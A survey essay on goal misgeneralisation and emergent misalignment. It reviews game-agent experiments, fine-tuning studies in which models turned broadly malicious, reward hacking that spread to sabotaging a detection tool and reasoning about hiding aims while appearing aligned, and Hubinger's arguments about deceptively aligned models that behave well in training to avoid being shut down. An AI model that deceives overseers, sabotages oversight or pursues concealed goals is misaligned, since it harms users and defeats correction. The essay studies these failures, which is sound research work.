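In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generated 100,000 training levels, so the agent had to learn to handle obstacles in general instead of memorising a route. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

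The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward in training had been correct, since only the coin earned points. But an agent that always ran right earned as much there as one that looked for the coin, and running right seems to have been easier to learn.

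Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more often, and randomising its position in more levels strengthened the effect.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and found that their agents missed it somewhat less often. So the coin had some influence even on agents that had seen it only at the end of the level during training.

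It was also unclear which wrong goal the agent had learnt, because "move right" and "get to the wall" both fit its behaviour. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learnt to move right, while the critic had learnt to value the wall.

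The same thing happened in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. It still relied on the corner when the cheese's position in training varied within a small region around it, which made the corner an imperfect guide. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the developers cared about the shape rather than the colour, and the training didn't distinguish between the two.

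In the keys-and-chests experiment, the proxy was collecting keys, a step towards the reward. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

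Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network might learn a proxy because it depends on features that are simpler for the network, or because it comes up more often than the real reward, as keys do, and so is easier to learn from. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

### A definition that also covers language models

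In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a broader definition that applies to any learning system, not only those trained with rewards. They call a model capable of a task in some situation if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well there. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

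This definition requires the model to be capable of the intended task, but not to represent a goal internally or want anything. If an agent ran to the end of the level because it could no longer find its way to the coin, even after tuning, Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability. They call their definition of "capable" provisional because it is hard to say in general what a network can do.

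One of their examples comes from another team's agent, which nobody designed to go wrong. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it is not given. During training, the world often contains an expert bot that visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The reward depends only on which spheres the agent itself visits.

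Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and repeatedly lost points for visiting the wrong sphere, even though it received its past reward as an input and so had the information it needed to detect the problem. It could still navigate a world full of obstacles, but it used that skill to follow its partner.

The language-model example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, by asking the user for their values and then giving the answer. With one or three unknowns, the model correctly asked for each value before answering. But when the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user replied. It did this even though the prompt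 told it to give the expression's value once it had the values of all the variables. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which fits all ten examples as well as the intended goal does.

### Why more capability can make the failure worse

When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert scored far below zero because it efficiently reached one wrong sphere after another. A competent system can do more harm than an incompetent one, which causes harm only by accident, because it can keep steering towards bad outcomes.

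An agent's growing capability can also create the new situation in which its goal fails. In another of their simulations, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. While the agent is still clumsy, there are plenty of trees, so chopping faster always earns more reward. As it gets better, it cuts down nearly all of them, and its reward then stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably. In a version where no trees grow back once all are gone, it never recovers. The agent left its familiar conditions because it had improved, as did the factory systems in Hebbar and Hubinger's example.

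A more capable system also has more ways to pursue a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes changes to software. People click a "merge" button to accept the changes they like, and the AI learns the goal of getting people to click it. At first, the best way to do that is to write useful software. If the AI becomes able to steal money and bribe people, that may work better. Shah and colleagues consider the details of this story quite implausible, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

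Understanding what people want would not necessarily prevent this. In another invented case, an AI learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it may know that she would now prefer video calls but still try to persuade her to meet in restaurants, because it learnt the goal of booking restaurants. A very capable system might also realise that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly. It could then behave as intended throughout training while pursuing a different goal, so its training scores would not reveal the problem.

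The argument is that a given mistake about the goal does more harm as a system becomes more capable. This does not imply that more capable systems are more likely to learn the wrong goal, and some may be better at working out the intended one.

### How much the game experiments prove

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined the case that AI systems might develop misaligned goals and seek power. She judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be fairly speculative.

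Her first objection is that the cases are artificial. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, sometimes with crude differences between training and testing, such as cheese that was always in the same corner in training. She found no real-world harm. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it would happen otherwise.

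Hadshar also thinks the examples establish only that the system behaves as if it had the wrong goal. An agent that runs to the right may have learnt a goal or may be following a rule of thumb, and researchers could not inspect its internals well enough to tell which.

Her remaining objection is that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a lack of competence. A skin-cancer classifier that has learnt to look for rulers in photographs may detect rulers very well but is bad at detecting cancer. Developers would probably notice that and not deploy it. If misgeneralised goals usually come with such failures, the dangerous combination of a wrong goal and intact competence may be rare.

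Langosco and colleagues had tried to address the last objection with a formal test. They calculated whether an agent's path through a grid was more likely if the agent was heading for some square or if it was following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. The probability of the goal-directed explanation was above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for paths of an agent that had lost its way. The test worked on these paths, but the researchers had constructed them themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

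Hadshar herself replies to the objection about behaviour that if a sufficiently capable system acts as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it. She also suggests that the evidence might be weak because the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough, or could not reason abstractly enough, to show the failure clearly. Later experiments on language models provide better evidence on some of these points.

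### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, an assistant answered a request for programming help with code that had a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, the model called for wiping out humanity or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

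In the most informative control, the training examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it and explained that they needed it to teach a computer security class. Models trained on these examples showed almost no broad misalignment, and neither did models trained on secure code. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving harmful code to someone who had not asked for it, not just on the code being flawed.

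The original training examples fit at least two descriptions of what the assistant was doing, a narrow one (writing insecure code) and a broad one (harming the person it is supposed to be helping). In the teaching examples, the assistant gives people what they want, so the broad description no longer fits. This resembles CoinRun, except that the developers there rewarded what they wanted, whereas Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model on bad behaviour. Their experiment shows how far a learnt behaviour can spread, but not that correct training produces a harmful goal.

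In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and to give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions.

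The definition of misalignment was fairly strict. An answer counted only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wanting more power did not count. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. One model, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when the user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

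These controls help address Hadshar's worry about competence. A model that had only become worse at answering questions might give poor financial advice, but it probably wouldn't recommend bank robbery. Wang and colleagues also replaced incoherent answers with new samples before scoring.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether broad misalignment depended on copying another model's bad answers, which might carry many subtle signs of bad intent. They instead trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward conveys much less information than a written answer. They conclude that broad misalignment takes little information to specify, perhaps because training draws on something already represented in the model.

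Subtly wrong health advice caused some broad misalignment when it made up only 25% of the dataset, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

### Why training produces the broad behaviour

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the thousand or so whose activity had grown most. They then steered the model with each one by adding its pattern to the network's activity while the model wrote an answer. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment.

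The most influential feature was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens the malicious ones, because strengthening them makes the bad answers more likely and lowers the loss. These characters also behave maliciously in other situations, so the fine-tuned model does too. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, some models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

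Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. Steering aligned models with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes the persona explanation more plausible, because a model could have learnt such characters from these stories.

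A competing explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model's existing alignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training on insecure code as eroding the internal structures that keep a model aligned. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against a simple version of this view, in which the only cause is a loss of safety training. They repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learnt to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, however, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned, so safety training seems to offer some protection there.

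The two explanations may both be partly right. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some helpful features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can realign the models. But for many of the features that worked best, suppressing them in the original model caused only limited misalignment. Losing these features therefore contributes to the misalignment but probably does not explain all of it.

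The persona explanation does not fully explain why training doesn't produce the narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice about medicine and behaves normally otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced this solution by training a model on bad medical advice and penalising it for changing its answers on other subjects. But the broad solution achieved a lower loss for the same amount of change to the parameters, and it held up better when the researchers disturbed the parameters at random. Both properties make ordinary training more likely to produce the broad solution.

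Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for other solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. They could also predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. Much of the outcome seems to depend on how the model already represents those questions. But a search over schedules for one task could easily miss a solution that another kind of training would find.

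### Replications and their limits

By 2026, researchers had reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, but the size of the effect varied widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight public models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice did not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same requests with good answers, and these showed almost no change.

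If $r$ is how often the original model misbehaves and $r'$ is how often the fine-tuned one does, they measure the shift as

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

The shift is the rise as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, if a model deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. The average shifts across all the datasets were as follows.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
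|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Hadshar's difficulty about competence applies here too. Ministral shifted most towards misalignment and also lost the most capability, so part of its score may reflect worse answers instead of worse intentions. But loss of capability doesn't explain the whole effect, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and shifted much less, and several models became more misaligned without losing any capability.

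A model's size did not predict how susceptible it was to emergent misalignment. The two newest models were the least affected, but the training may have barely changed one of them, Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In Qwen3.8-27B, these were added to the attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text to one another, in only 16 of the 64 layers. The model's near-zero result therefore does not necessarily mean that it is resistant to emergent misalignment.

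Insecure code was the dataset that started this line of research, but averaged over the eight models, training on it produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions in Betley and colleagues' original test. It did increase discrimination by 0.18, an effect those questions did not detect. More generally, a single score gives a reasonable idea of how much a model has changed, but not of how it will behave. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

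Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs. They also used language models to judge the answers, and earlier work had found that the choice of judge and threshold can substantially change the measured rate.

It is also unclear how lasting the change is. Wang and colleagues largely undid the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 short training steps on secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples were enough to realign a model, but then traced most of this effect to a difference in response length. With that difference removed, the models could be pushed back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable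 internal signs of emergent misalignment. This suggests caution about relying on the toxic persona as a warning sign, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI results, which came from other models and data.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues deliberately trained models on insecure code, and Wang and colleagues deliberately trained them on bad advice. Reward hacking is a more realistic case because developers don't intend it. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests report success without fixing the program. Ordinary training can reinforce this whenever the evaluator fails to notice.

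The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how such a habit might develop. A model first exploits a weakness in one task. With repeated training against imperfect evaluators, it may learn the more general strategy of doing whatever it can get the evaluator to reward, and apply that strategy to new tasks. This resembles the behaviour of an evaluation simulator, extended from answering questions to taking actions.

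Wang and colleagues found a limited version of this spread. They trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, and the models then showed more deception and oversight sabotage. The models scored 0% for misalignment on the standard emergent misalignment questions, even though the toxic persona feature was more active than before.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to these cheats. They did not train the model to deceive people or damage anything.

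The model learnt to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores also rose sharply on tests of other misbehaviour, including cooperation with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while concealing other aims.

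Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly solved the problem. After this training, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training, but remained misaligned on some tasks where it had to act on its own. Testing it only in chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

When researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, it still cheated but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Learning to exploit a test therefore need not make a model hostile. The wider misbehaviour appears to depend on whether the model has learnt to treat cheating as something a bad assistant does, much as the meaning of the behaviour mattered in Betley and colleagues' teaching control.

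Fewer of Hadshar's objections apply to this study than to the games. The coding tasks were real, and deliberately sabotaging a tool takes competence. But the researchers had told the model about the cheats and selected tasks where the cheats would work. The study shows that realistic training can produce broad misalignment, but not how often it does. It also doesn't establish whether the model had acquired a lasting goal or a tendency to act like a certain kind of character. As in the work on bad advice, the training rewarded behaviour that the developers did not want, so the failure began with a mistake in the evaluation and spread well beyond it.

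Even a serious incident may not by itself prove that a model has misgeneralised a goal. Suppose that agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. They might have learnt in training to pursue a high score, or they might simply have been trying to complete the test.

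## Why training prefers some fits to others

In CoinRun, the training rewards did not favour seeking the coin over running right, so the agents' preference for running right came from the inductive bias. Researchers have proposed a few general preferences that might make up this bias, and some have used them to predict what goals a very capable model would acquire.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates inductive bias with an example he credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort pictures into two classes, one showing blue objects of one shape and the other showing red objects of a different shape. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit every label. The developers then swap the colours. A network that had learnt shape would sort the objects as before, while one that had learnt colour would reverse its answers. According to Hubinger,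 the network always follows colour, because that rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement.

In a comment on the talk, Alex Turner objected that the data matter more than ease of implementation. He cited image classifiers, which often use texture in place of shape. Developers commonly train these classifiers on small random crops of each picture, which may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Turner said that networks trained on larger crops reliably learn shape. Hubinger replied that neither factor matters "more", since the data and the inductive bias jointly determine what a network learns.

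Hubinger's reply is correct but incomplete. Turner's case is closer to the skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks than to the coloured shapes. If most crops hide the outline, shape fits the training data less well than texture, so the inductive bias is not choosing between two equally good fits.

### Four proposed preferences

A prior assigns a weight to each possible rule before any data come in. The Solomonoff prior favours rules with short descriptions. In a fixed general-purpose programming language, a program of $L$ bits gets the weight $2^{-L}$, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A rule's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it. No computer can calculate these sums exactly, so the prior is an idealised preference for simplicity.

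The circuit prior favours rules that a small circuit can compute. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations without loops. A short program can add two numbers of any length by repeating the same instructions for each digit, but a circuit needs separate parts for each digit. The size of a circuit therefore reflects how much computation the rule takes as well as how long its description is.

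The speed prior favours rules that need little computation, especially those with few sequential steps. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can take in one pass. Developers could also add a softer pressure by rewarding a model for reaching its answer sooner.

Salience depends on what the network has already learnt. After pre-training, a network represents some features strongly, so fine-tuning can teach it a rule that uses them by changing the parameters only slightly. This may be why nearly every method in Canavan and colleagues' experiments sorted political statements by leaning, and why fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens a general "toxic persona". Preferring salient features is like preferring short descriptions in a language supplied by pre-training, in which a rule that takes a long program to define from scratch may be very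 short.

A preference for simple rules can conflict with a preference for fast ones. Suppose a model must classify numbers below 1,000 as prime or not prime. It could test each number for divisors, which takes a short program but many steps, or look up the answer in a stored table, which takes a longer description but very few steps. A simplicity prior favours the division test, and a strong speed prior favours the table. Both rules give the same answers below 1,000, but only the division test works on larger numbers.

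### What a difference of ten bits means

The odds between two rules $A$ and $B$ after seeing labels $D$ are

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{2^{-L(A)}}{2^{-L(B)}}.$$

If $A$ takes 50 bits to describe and $B$ takes 60, the last fraction is $2^{10}$, so the simplicity prior favours $A$ by 1,024 to 1. If both rules fit all the labels, the fraction before it equals 1, and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many labels there are.

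Labels that only one rule fits can change the odds quickly. If 1% of labels are wrong, for example, a label that agrees with $B$ and conflicts with $A$ favours $B$ by 99 to 1. Two such labels favour it by 9,801 to 1, which outweighs the prior and leaves $B$ ahead by nearly 10 to 1. A couple of pictures with swapped colours could therefore overturn the prior preference, but in a domain where nobody can supply them, that preference may still determine which rule the model follows.

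Real training does not follow this calculation exactly. The CoinRun agents shifted gradually towards pursuing the coin as it was moved in more of the training levels, whereas an ideal reasoner with a fixed prior would have needed far fewer examples.

The number of bits also depends on the programming language. Any program in one language can run in another through an interpreter, so switching languages changes description lengths by at most the length of the interpreter. But an interpreter may take thousands of bits, enough to reverse a difference of ten. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that "simplicity" is therefore too ambiguous to support predictions about networks. If we choose a language that gives likely rules short descriptions, calling a rule simple just means it is likely. To predict what training will produce,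 researchers need evidence about which rules are simple for real networks.

### Evidence from network size and random networks

Some of this evidence comes from an experiment, described by Hubinger, that trained language models of different sizes on a translation task. Performance on new examples was worst at about the size where the model could only just fit the training data and improved again in larger models, a pattern called double descent. Hubinger infers that the fastest model that fits the data would generalise poorly. A larger network can use a simpler algorithm that takes more computation, and he thinks simpler algorithms suit real-world data better than faster ones.

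The experiment varied the number of parameters rather than computation alone, which weakens the inference. A network with fewer parameters also takes fewer bits to write down, so the same result could be evidence against a crude preference for short descriptions. Hubinger's reading requires that the algorithm inside a large network can be simple even if its full list of parameters is long. He suggests a test. If researchers could make rules available to a network in order of simplicity, he would expect double descent to disappear.

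Mingard and colleagues studied inductive bias more directly by asking whether gradient descent finds functions about as often as random sampling would. Developers usually draw a network's initial parameters at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Instead of training one such network, one could draw many, discard those that do badly on the training data, and count how often each function appears among the rest. Mingard and colleagues compared each function's probability under this sampling with its probability under gradient descent. According to Hubinger, the two were correlated and "pretty similar", with some differences.

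If this holds widely, the chance that gradient descent finds a given function is roughly proportional to the number of random networks that compute it. Training would then favour functions that many parameter settings produce, and the path training took would matter little. Hubinger concluded that most of the inductive bias may come from how random parameters map to functions. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards this view, though he considered strong path dependence a real possibility.

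Random sampling and gradient descent could match closely on average and still differ on rare functions that matter. If random sampling produced a dangerous function once in a million draws and gradient descent produced it once in a thousand runs, the overall correlation might barely change. The comparison also starts from random parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained network. A similar sampling model of fine-tuning would have to give more probability to functions close to what the network already computes.

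### Three kinds of model that train perfectly

Hubinger applied these ideas to goals. He asked what kind of model would result if training were so varied that a model could score perfectly only by fully understanding what its developers wanted. Moving the coin around in CoinRun, for instance, would rule out agents that merely run right. But several kinds of model would still score perfectly under such varied training.

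He describes them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. Suppose the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and he studies it closely to learn what it says. Blaise Pascal, who argued that betting on God's existence is prudent, follows it to stay out of hell, though he would rather be doing something else.

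Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to the intended one, such as "do what these people want". A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well in training to survive unchanged and pursue that goal later. An evaluation simulator need not have any further goal.

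To compare their complexity, Hubinger treats each model as having a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal:

$$L=L_{\text{world}}+L_{\text{planning}}+L_{\text{goal}}.$$

All three kinds of model need to understand the world and plan well, so he assumes they differ only in the length of the goal's description. An internally aligned model has to store the full intended goal. A corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer to that goal, which must pick out the right thing in every training situation. A deceptively aligned model can store any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because it uses its knowledge of training to work out how to behave in the meantime.

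The lengths in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Hubinger describes.

| Kind of model | What the goal contains | Bits for a simple task | Bits for a complex task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The intended goal in full | 20 | 500 |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reliable pointer to the intended goal | 30 | 60 |
| Deceptively aligned | Any simple long-term goal | 40 | 40 |

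On the simple task, the internally aligned model has the shortest goal. On the complex one, the deceptively aligned model's goal is 20 bits shorter than the corrigibly aligned model's, so a simplicity prior favours it by about a million to one. The deceptive goal stays the same length however complicated the developers' intentions become. Hubinger therefore worried more about models trained to satisfy people or act in the world than about models that only predict text, because prediction is a simple objective.

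A bias towards speed favours the other two kinds of model, because a deceptively aligned model has to work out each time that behaving well now serves its long-term goal. Hubinger sees some hope in this but doubts that developers would accept a strong speed bias, since it would probably make their models generalise worse. A milder version would reward a model for using little computation on each input. The model might then solve easy problems without any deceptive reasoning, but it could still reason deceptively on hard ones.

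Hubinger concluded that training would favour deceptively aligned models by default, and he reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis of the path that training takes. In the discussion of the talk, he put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and 70% if they kept scaling up language modelling. He asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously, and he did not know how strongly training would favour deception. If the preference were 10 bits, a modest change to training might overcome it, but if it were 10,000 bits, developers might have to rethink training altogether.

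### Where a model stores the intended goal

The simplicity comparison assumes that a deceptively aligned model doesn't need to encode a description of the intended goal. Robert Kirk objected that it does, because such a model can behave perfectly in training only if it represents what the developers want. Its world model must therefore include the training objective and some way of referring to it. An internally aligned model could use the same reference as its goal, without needing a second copy of everything the objective involves.

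In the invented example, suppose every model's picture of the world already contains the 500-bit description, and referring to it takes 15 bits. The model that pursues the intended goal now needs 15 bits for its goal, compared with 40 for the deceptive model. The advantage has reversed, and it no longer grows with the complexity of the task.

Hubinger gives a partial answer in his talk. He distinguishes a network's parameters, which training has to set, from its activations, which the network computes for each input. A deceptively aligned model need not store the intended goal in its parameters if it can work out, while running, what the training process rewards. This takes extra computation but no extra information in the parameters. He also thinks a correct pointer to the intended goal is hard to specify. A model could represent "what the developers want" as what a certain person says,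 or what a certain computer records, and each version would fail in some training situation. Similarly, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer is wrong if it sees a person first.

But a corrigibly aligned model could also work out the details while it runs, so it would need only a short instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. The disagreement is then about whether that instruction takes more bits than "collect gold coins for ever". Kirk also questions whether the long-term goal takes so few bits, since the model needs a conception of the long term and some goals make sense only within a single task. Simply extending a goal such as "start finishing when the time is nearly up" does not make it a long-term goal.

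Kirk's objection removes the strongest part of the simplicity argument, though it does not make deceptive alignment unlikely. If the model's representation of the world already includes a description of the intended goal, a complicated goal may be only slightly harder to adopt than a simple one. Which goal is easier then depends on salience, meaning which concepts the network has and how easily it can refer to them. Counting bits in a general-purpose language does not measure this.

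### The dispute over counting

Hubinger introduced his simplicity comparison with a rougher counting argument. He argued that there is essentially one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and a great many ways to be Pascal, who can care about almost anything. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a similar argument in a report on "scheming", his term for deceptive alignment. Many goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so training may be more likely to produce a schemer.

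Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They take the case of a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contains 992 of the pairs. The number of functions that fit the training set perfectly is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

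A function drawn at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new sum right. Almost none of the functions would get even half of the new sums right, yet trained networks do generalise to them. Counting fits, as we did with the 16.8 million in the ten-feature example but on a vastly larger scale, therefore predicts the results of real training very badly.

Networks can also fit their training data in ways that fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. Those networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad solutions lay nearby in parameter space.

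Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake to misuse of the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A die lands on each face equally often because people designed it that way. If we divided its possible resting positions by angle rather than by face, the principle would wrongly predict that it often lands on a corner.

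They also reject the idea that a model stores its goal in a separate slot. Suppose a hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that an internal classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched harder, it would probably find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would not become a schemer determined to avoid lawsuits. They treat statements about a model's goals as summaries of patterns in its behaviour, and think predictions should start from the behaviour in the training data. They put the chance that scheming would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

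Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. The argument he has in mind is about the number of programs, and many programs can compute the same function. Suppose a program has to fill a file of 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 that can contain anything, such as comments the computer ignores, so $2^{900}$ files implement it. A rule that takes 110 bits leaves 890, so $2^{890}$ files implement it. This means 1,024 times as many files implement the shorter rule, the same ratio as under the simplicity prior. By this count, far more programs implement ordinary addition than a table of arbitrary answers, so the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise.

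This defends counting as a method, but it does not establish the conclusion about schemers. Belrose replied that gradient descent is nothing like choosing a random program, so results about one need not apply to the other. Hubinger agreed that counting over a network's parameters would be better, but said that nobody understood them well enough to do it. Mingard and colleagues' comparison suggests that such a count would be informative. But to apply it to goals, researchers would have to identify which of the random networks that fit the training data are deceptively aligned.

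Carlsmith defended a weaker version of the argument in a reply to Belrose and Pope. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a good deal of weight to his having gone to a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that he recently played golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, that is little evidence about what he eats. Similarly, training's avoidance of overfitting is little evidence about whether it avoids scheming, unless overfitting and scheming have something in common. Training's preference for simple functions could be the link, but the original dispute was about whether non-schemers are simpler than schemers.

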